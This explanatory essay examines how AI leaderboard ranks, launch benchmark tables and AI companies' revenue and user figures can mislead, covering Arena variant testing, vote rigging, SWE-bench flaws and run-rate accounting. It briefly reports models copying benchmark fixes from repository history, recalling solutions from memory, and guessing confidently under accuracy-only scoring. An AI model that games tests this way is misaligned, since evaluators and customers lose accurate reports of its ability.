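This allows Arena to compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and A should beat C 76% of the time. The prediction works only if preferences are consistent in this way, chains of battles connect all the models, and the votes are a fair sample of what each model can do.

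### What a high rank is worth

A high rank can win customers and help a company hire engineers, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). It may also help a company raise money, though nobody has measured by how much. Some people outside the companies also have a financial stake, because traders on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have bet on which company's model will top Arena's ranking at the end of a month.

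虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, about three hours before its parent company Alphabet discussed its quarterly results with investors. The timing may have been a coincidence. The model took first place on the Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. It led by only one or two points, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that only selected users had access to it. Despite the top ranking, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% at one point that evening after disappointing advertising revenue and negative cash flow.

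### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its launch announcement, Meta mentioned an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417, enough for second place on the LMArena leaderboard, but people could download only a different version. A few days later, LMArena stated that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters (both quoted in Willison 2025).

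LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Decoder, that version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, though Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models on Epoch's capability index at the time of release.

Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Tuning a version to please voters was substitution, while using that version's score to advertise another model was closer to relabelling.

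LMArena has new rules against releasing a different model under the tested model's name. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, LMArena removes the model until it can retest it. A company can still tune the released model to please voters.

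### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the leaderboard had broader problems. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles.

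To find unreleased models, the researchers collected random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. TechCrunch points out that this method isn't foolproof. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. A developer could see how all its variants scored and publish only the best result.

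Developers also received unequal amounts of data. Each battle gives a developer a real user's question, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and a group of 83 models with downloadable weights 29.7% combined. Big companies' models also appeared more often. Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

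To test whether Arena data help, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with Arena-style questions. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is not direct evidence of how people would vote. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without getting much better in general, but the size of the effect on the real leaderboard is unknown.

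### How much the best of several equal variants gains

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Such a margin corresponds to a standard error σ of about 11. If a developer tests N identical variants and publishes the highest rating, its expected gain is

gain = σ × e_N

where e_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

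| Identical variants tested | e_N | Expected gain in rating | Apparent win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 52% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 53% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 54% |

Selecting the top-scoring variant is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since the winner is partly the luckiest. A gain of 22 points hardly changes how often a model wins, but it can change its rank. Two identical copies of a model were only 17 points apart, yet four other models ranked between them.

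The paper's simulation produced larger gains, but its figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For evenly matched models, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 6 at 3,000 votes. The formula then gives a gain of about 14 points for the best of 50 variants, which is close to Arena's estimate.

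The advantage a variant gains from lucky early votes shrinks as new votes come in. Suppose a developer picks the best of 27 variants after 1,000 votes each, and the winner then collects 2,000 more. Only a third of its votes now come from before the selection, so the expected advantage from luck falls from 22 points to about 7. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove it completely.

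Real variants differ from one another. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, and got ratings of 1097 and 1059. Arena argues that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model, and that any substantial gain must come from a real improvement. This is true if "best" means the model that Arena's voters like most. Each finalist did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, so the votes could have decided which one customers received.

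Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. It also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. But it still lets developers test several variants and sends them the results privately, although the researchers had asked it to publish every result and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

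### False votes and attractive formatting

An attacker who wants to help a particular model on a voting-based leaderboard first has to recognise its anonymous answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that attackers can do this with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the leaderboard, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

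An attacker who votes only for the model they want to promote makes slow progress, because that model appears in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method. All the ratings depend on one another, so an attacker can help a model by voting strategically in battles between other models. In the paper's simulation, which used about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank.

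Neither paper found that anyone had done this. The first team worked with the leaderboard's operators on defences that make an attack more expensive, such as login requirements and limits on how often people can vote. A trader with a large bet on a close race might still find an attack worthwhile.

Honest voters can also favour an answer for its looks. In August 2024, the leaderboard's operators introduced style control, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

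log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means the length of an answer and how many headings, lists and bold passages it has. The correction for style estimates each feature's effect on votes together with the models' strengths. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

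Style control can correct too much or too little. A long answer may be better because it contains more information, so adjusting for length can remove some real quality along with the effect of padding. Style control also doesn't adjust for features it doesn't measure, such as a flattering or cheerful tone. The experimental Llama 4 fell only from second to fifth place under style control, while the released version came 32nd without it. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but length and formatting evidently explained little of the gap.

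### How a launch table can flatter a model

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of competing models. The table can mislead even if every score in it is correct.

The programs and tools around a model, known as a harness or scaffold, can matter more than the model's version. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. Forlini reports that the organisation behind the test confirmed that figure for a particularly powerful harness but measured 63% with the standard one. The lower score was still well ahead of any other publicly available model's, but a reader who compared the 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would overestimate the difference.

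Developers can also let a model think longer. OpenAI states that each score it reports is the model's highest at any effort setting. This is another way of picking the best of several attempts, and the setting with the highest score may not be one that customers use or can afford. In OpenAI's table for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, the model scored 78.3% on a test called Agents' Last Exam at the second-highest setting and 77.6% at the highest. More thinking didn't help there, so the higher score may be partly luck.

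The same comparison put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 72.8%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), OpenAI said in a footnote that it had left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had used a backup model. There is a case for excluding another model's answers, but customers would have received them too. OpenAI's chart also showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 77.4%, almost level with Astra, but OpenAI didn't mention it in the text of the announcement.

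OpenAI changed several figures in the GPT-6 Astra announcement after first posting it on September 3. Forlini compared archived copies.

| Figure | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hard mathematics test | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hard mathematics test | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

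Most of these changes briefly made GPT-6 Astra look better, but some helped competitors. For instance, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical test. OpenAI said most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because developers often change the model version, the harness and the grading in the last days before a launch.

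Outsiders can't easily tell noise from selection here. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI hadn't published the number of questions in its hallucination test. If the test had 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 2 points, and a second run could easily give 2%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.2 points, and chance could not explain that difference.

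On launch day, Artificial Analysis' independent *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's page called it a new generation of intelligence. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since the model also used fewer tokens and scored two points higher on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. OpenAI could lead with the tests that showed the most improvement.

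### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

For a while, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks describes a real problem in a public Python project. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it, and the fix must pass all of them. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after experienced engineers reviewed the original tasks and removed bad ones.

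In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that was not in the task description.

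About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are bad. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A score above about 84% could be a sign that a model remembers the original code.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the descriptions from memory for some of the tasks. This doesn't prove that any developer cheated, because the projects are public and a company that trains on public code can easily include the solutions by accident.

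OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken as well, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

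The best score, 80.3%, was suspiciously high for a test with so many errors. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the tasks broken, including 4.1% with tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The other 23.3% had problems such as overly strict tests or missing instructions. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score 76.7%, so models that reached 80.3% must have passed some of them by guessing luckily, inferring a project's conventions or knowing the original solution.

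OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of benchmarks its own models compete on, but Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from a project's stored history instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that after the test was replaced, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, at 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests, so one faulty test had changed the order near the top of the index.

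### Why counting only correct answers rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the benchmark deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9), and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

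Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports both kinds of score. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

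A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all answers are wrong.

The choice of score determined which model came first in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon led on the net score. The remaining numbers in this table are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score |
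|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. A customer who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while one who can't check would be better off with Carbon.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. The previous Astra's rate was 50%, according to 极客公园. Google's rate also increased, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Carbon, while its Intelligence Index score rose nine points.

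These figures don't show that either company trained its models to guess in order to climb a ranking. A model's rate can also rise because it has learned the easier facts, leaving questions it is confidently mistaken about. Google's low rates show that a leading model needn't guess half the time, but competition on accuracy alone gives a developer little reason to fix the problem.

### What is one point worth?

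According to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), even an honest score can usually show only which of two models is better, not by how much. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

A company can describe a benchmark improvement in whichever way sounds best. If its model improves from 90% to 95%, the score rises by five percentage points, the number of errors halves, and the odds of a correct answer roughly double, from 9:1 to 19:1. Measured by odds, the improvement equals a rise from 50% to 68%.

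Arena's ratings avoid part of this problem. An extra 120 points doubles a model's predicted odds of winning against any opponent. But the ratings measure success in winning votes, and Lewis argues that nobody knows how to convert those odds into a measure of any other ability.

Epoch AI's capability index uses a standard S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into units of capability. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data equally well and give different distances between models, though the ranking would barely change. The scale can also change when the tests change. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points in September 2026 and 57 in November, after revising its index.

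The choice of unit can determine whether progress looks steady or explosive. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds this implausible and notes that the percentage of METR's tasks that models complete has risen much more evenly, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

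Lewis also questions the acceleration that Epoch AI found in its index in 2024. Many new mathematics and programming benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. These benchmarks separate strong models more sharply than older tests did, which could make steady progress look like acceleration. Epoch found a similar change in two of three other measures, but Lewis thinks the same artefact could have affected both. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

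For many purposes, the order of the models is enough. A buyer wants to know which model is better, and a law that applies above a certain score works as long as higher scores mean more capable models. But an agreement to slow progress to a certain number of points a year would only work if every point represented the same amount of capability, and none of these scales can guarantee that.

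## What do AI revenue, user and adoption figures measure?

Revenue is some evidence of how much people value AI, because a company earns it only if somebody pays, and a dollar, unlike a benchmark point, has a fixed size. But companies choose which dollars to count and over what period, and those choices can double a headline figure. Companies have even more choice in how they count users, because no accounting standard defines a user.

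### Four figures for one company

Recognised revenue is the value of what a company delivered during a period, calculated under accounting rules. If a customer pays for a year in advance, each month's revenue includes only a twelfth of the payment. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a year. Bookings are the total value of the contracts customers signed during a period. Committed contracts, also called backlog, are what customers have agreed to buy but the company hasn't yet delivered.

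Suppose an AI company has revenue of $8 million in July, $10 million in August and $12 million in September. Half of this revenue comes from older contracts, on which the company still had $60 million to deliver when the quarter began. In late September, a customer signs a three-year contract worth $180 million, starting in October.

| Measure | Calculation | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue for the quarter | 8 + 10 + 12 | $30 million |
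| Run-rate revenue | 12 × 12 | $144 million |
| Run-rate plus a year of the new contract | 144 + 60 | $204 million |
| Bookings for the quarter | 180 | $180 million |
| Committed contracts at the end of September | 60 − 15 + 180 | $225 million |

All five figures are correct, but only the first measures what customers received that quarter. The run-rate is based on the assumption that every month will be like September. If the new customer can cancel after a year, $120 million of the bookings may never become revenue.

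Run-rate has no standard definition. According to an October 2026 Bloomberg report cited in 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, some companies extrapolate from a month or a quarter, while others add up the contract value they expect over the next twelve months. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Using 28 days is sensible because calendar months vary in length. If daily sales were constant, a run-rate based on a 31-day month would be 11% higher than one based on a 28-day February.

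A large gap between run-rate and yearly revenue doesn't show that anyone manipulated either number. Anthropic had about $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, while its published run-rate had passed $9 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run-rate at $1 billion at the start of that year. If a company's sales grow ninefold over a year at a steady monthly pace, its final run-rate (the last month's revenue multiplied by 12) is about 2.3 times the year's revenue. Anthropic's ratio was about 2, so growth alone can explain the gap.

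Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compares focusing on run-rates with studying a kindergarten child's report card. Yearly totals can also mislead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The same filing shows revenue of $386 million for 2024, which is below the $500 million tier in the American state laws, although Anthropic's run-rate was already about twice that tier at the end of that year.

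### Gross and net

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $16 and the developer's other costs are $60.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's share, as an expense | $16 | None |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $24 | $24 |
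| Profit as a share of revenue | 24% | 29% |

The developer has the same amount of money whether it reports revenue gross or net, but gross reporting makes the business look larger and net reporting makes it look more profitable per dollar of sales.

Under American accounting rules (GAAP), a developer records the full price of a sale if it is the principal and only its own share if it is an agent. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the test is largely who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and records the full price. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

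OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report summarised by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards. In 2025, $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, or 47% of the total, went through Amazon and Google, and Reuters estimated that the two kept $351 million, about 16 cents per dollar. Anthropic counts that share as revenue, and subtracting it would have lowered the company's total by just under 8%. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar range of 6–10%. That range comes to $4 billion to $6.5 billion on a run-rate of $65 billion, so OpenAI's claim of "billions" is fair, but the method explains only a small part of Anthropic's lead.

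### OpenAI's third quarter of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, or run-rate, was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*) corrected the figure to $50 billion. OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue by adding partner sales it normally leaves out, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. News reports then repeated the higher figure without that explanation.

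The quarterly result followed in November. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported it first, citing a person familiar with the matter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI gave investors the details on a November 10 call. Revenue was up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and was almost triple that of a year earlier.

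Multiplying the quarter's $10 billion by four gives $40 billion, but the run-rate would have been higher by the end of the quarter because sales were rising. If sales grew steadily at 50% a quarter, September brought in about $3.8 billion, for a run-rate of $46 billion, and October's run-rate would have been about $52 billion. The corrected figure of $50 billion falls between these two estimates. The original $70 billion doesn't fit OpenAI's usual method, because it would have required $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together.

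OpenAI's gross figure was 40% higher than its net figure, compared with 6–10% for Anthropic. Either OpenAI's partners keep far more of each sale, or far more of its business goes through them. For example, if OpenAI recorded a fifth of what partners' customers paid, a $20 billion difference would mean those customers spent $25 billion a year. The gross figure would then be a reasonable estimate of demand for OpenAI's models but a poor estimate of the money OpenAI has to spend.

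The choice can reverse the order of the two companies. Anthropic reached $65 billion at the end of July, which is between OpenAI's $50 billion and $70 billion figures. The quarterly figures are a better comparison because they cover the same three months. Raising OpenAI's $10 billion by the same 40% gives $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's $17 billion.

董 reports that OpenAI expects its run-rate to approach $70 billion by the end of the year without grossing up. The same headline figure could therefore appear twice within a few months and measure different things.

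### Anthropic's slower summer

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. The first version of its prospectus gave third-quarter revenue as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) converted this to about $16.9 billion in *Anthropic, First Read*. The multiple sounds more impressive than the dollar figure because it starts from a very small number, but the dollar figure shows that revenue grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second.

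Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter's results. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that a company could hardly prepare full statements to the required standard in 26 days and that readers could work out the result anyway. An amendment a week later supports this view. It gives revenue of $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

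Third-quarter revenue of about $16.9 billion was 47% higher than in the second quarter, but much of that growth had come by the end of July. The annual run-rate was then $65 billion, which implies revenue of about $5.4 billion for July and leaves $11.5 billion for August and September. Sales in those two months must then have grown by only about 4% a month, compared with nearly 14% if the 47% had been spread evenly over the quarter. Comparing the run-rate with quarterly revenue therefore reveals a slowdown that neither figure shows alone, although some of it may be seasonal, and a run-rate may include items that recognised revenue excludes.

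Revenue, user and adoption figures don't measure profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it rented expensive computing power at short notice. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

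### When the investor is also the supplier

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue, plus a gain if the developer's valuation rises. The sale is real, since the computers do real work and the developer may sell the results to paying customers. But the $10 billion is poor evidence of demand for AI, because the cloud company supplied the money.

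Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $74 billion on paper. Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon also sells Anthropic's models to its own customers. Unlike the loop in the example, these resales bring in money from customers. They pay Amazon, which keeps its share and passes on the rest, so the 47% of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google was mostly customers' money rather than the two companies' own.

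Outsiders have trouble tracing these connections. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its suppliers' and investors' filings from that year. Only four of the eighteen relationships were named by both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) also differed by $15.7 billion.

Committed contracts can extend the same dependence many years ahead. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppliers can include much of this in their backlog, although Anthropic can pay it only if its sales keep growing or investors provide more money.

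Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Whether Anthropic meets such a target could depend on how the contract defines revenue. If it counted net revenue, a customer who switched from buying directly to buying through a cloud provider would reduce the revenue counted toward the target, even while using the same amount of AI.

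### Users, tokens and seats

Suppose an email program with 100 million users adds a feature that summarises messages automatically. In one week, 40 million people see a summary, 6 million click on one and 1 million use the feature on at least three days. The company could truthfully announce 100 million people with access, 40 million weekly users or 6 million active users, though only the 6 million who clicked chose to use the feature.

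Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users in July 2025. Most of those people had simply searched for something. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which OpenAI announced in October 2025, had to open the product, so that number is better evidence that people want it. However, someone who asked ChatGPT one question is counted the same as someone who worked with it all week.

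The number of tokens that models read and write indicates how heavily people use AI. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion by October. But a reasoning model may write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, so a company can increase its count elevenfold by making such a model the default, without gaining a user. The indicator has drifted when developers do this to get better answers, but it would be substitution if they did it to report a larger number.

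Paid seats are licences, usually bought by an employer for its staff. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million seats for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, about 3% of its 450 million commercial Office seats. A paid seat shows that someone was willing to pay, but an employer might buy 10,000 seats and have 3,000 people use them in a typical week. Active seats count only those that people use, and the seller decides how often someone must use a seat for it to count as active.

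Anthropic's prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. The measure excludes new customers, and it rises sharply when companies move from small trials of a product to wider use.

Companies outside AI have shown how much a new definition can change a reported figure. Until the end of 2019, Netflix counted a viewing when a household watched 70% of a film or an episode. In January 2020 it lowered the requirement to two minutes, and said this raised its counts by about 35% on average. In February 2019 Twitter, whose monthly users had fallen to 321 million, announced that it would soon stop publishing that number and publish daily users who could see advertisements instead. It had 126 million of these, 9% more than a year earlier. The switch replaced a falling figure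 with a rising one, although Twitter also had a good reason for it, since advertisers pay to reach those users.

### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks, and about 10% said yes. It then changed the wording to cover any business function, and the rate jumped to about 17%. A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series would therefore show a sudden surge in adoption, caused mostly by the change in wording.

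Other sources from the same year reported much higher rates. The consulting firm McKinsey reported that 88% of respondents worked in organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that about 45% of its American business customers were paying for AI products. Gallup surveyed employees instead of businesses and found that about 45% had used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about 10% used it daily.

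| Survey, late 2025 | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | US businesses, most of them small | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | The same | AI in any business function, last two weeks | About 17% |
| Ramp | Ramp's customers | A payment for an AI product | About 45% |
| McKinsey | People who answered its survey, many at large firms | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |
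| Gallup | US employees | Use at work a few times a year or more | About 45% |

These results are compatible. In an economy of 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each, if 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then 17% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of all workers. The share of workers who use AI could be much lower, because a firm of 500 can answer yes even if only one department uses it.

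Payments are probably the most useful of these measures for an investor estimating future sales, although they miss free tools and AI built into other software. Gallup's figure for daily users is more informative than a count of firms for someone studying how AI affects jobs.

### Do investors see through the definitions?

A company misstates its revenue if it records a sale that never happened or breaks accounting rules. Regulators have also pursued companies for false claims about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic count partner sales differently, but neither invented sales or broke accounting rules by doing so, and Mills reports that both comply with GAAP. Reporting a run-rate gross instead of net is relabelling, because the business stays the same. It is lawful if the company explains what it has done. Damodaran accepts either gross or net reporting as long as a company is consistent and clear.

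The investors who asked OpenAI for a comparable number evidently knew about the difference. But according to 董, investors who tried to put the two companies' figures on the same basis concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately.

Traders in the wider market seem to have been less well informed. Technology shares fell on October 8, when the correction came out, partly because the lower estimate raised doubts about OpenAI's growth. If traders had already known that $70 billion was a gross figure, the correction should have had little effect. But one day's trading is weak evidence, because many other things move share prices.

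Older research on listed companies supports this. In 2003, Jeffrey Doyle, Russell Lundholm and Mark Soliman studied "pro forma" earnings, which are profit figures that leave out expenses the company chooses to exclude. The more a company left out, the less cash it tended to generate in later years, and share prices didn't fully reflect this when the company announced its results. Those investors could look up the standard profit figure, but someone reading about a private AI company's run-rate often has no audited figure to check it against.

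## Why might a developer overstate a model to investors and understate it to regulators?

A developer seeking investment has a reason to make its model look powerful. Investors can eventually check a revenue claim against audited accounts, but they have much less to go on when a company describes how capable its AI is. The developer also has a reason to make the same model look harmless to regulators, who could impose extra duties or delay its release if they thought it was dangerous.

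It is difficult for a developer to tell investors and regulators different things because both can read the same launch page. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so a regulator could use a boast to investors as evidence. But a developer can please both audiences without contradicting itself by describing a model as very capable and very well controlled. Misleading statements about control are more likely to go uncorrected, because few outsiders can check them, while customers test the model's capabilities every day.

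### When a public claim is believable

In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a statement can sometimes be credible in public when it would not be in private, because the speaker faces both audiences' reactions. Suppose a developer can announce that its new model is a breakthrough, and a regulator imposes costly duties on anyone who makes that announcement. The announcement brings in $200 million from investors if the model is a breakthrough, but only $20 million before customers notice if it is ordinary.

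| Cost of the duties | Developer with a breakthrough | Developer with an ordinary model | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Announces | Announces | Nothing |
| $50 million | Announces | Stays silent | Which model is the breakthrough |
| $300 million | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nothing |

Current laws are closest to the top row because they tie most duties to compute and revenue. An impressive announcement therefore usually adds no legal burden, so developers have little reason to hold back. A rule that stopped the release of any model described as dangerous would be closer to the bottom row.

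### Why silence should be bad news

Developers can also say nothing. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this should rarely help a company that has good evidence about its product. Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and any developer can prove its score for free. If customers assume that silent developers are average, with a score of 50, everyone above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish, so customers are right to treat silence as a bad sign.

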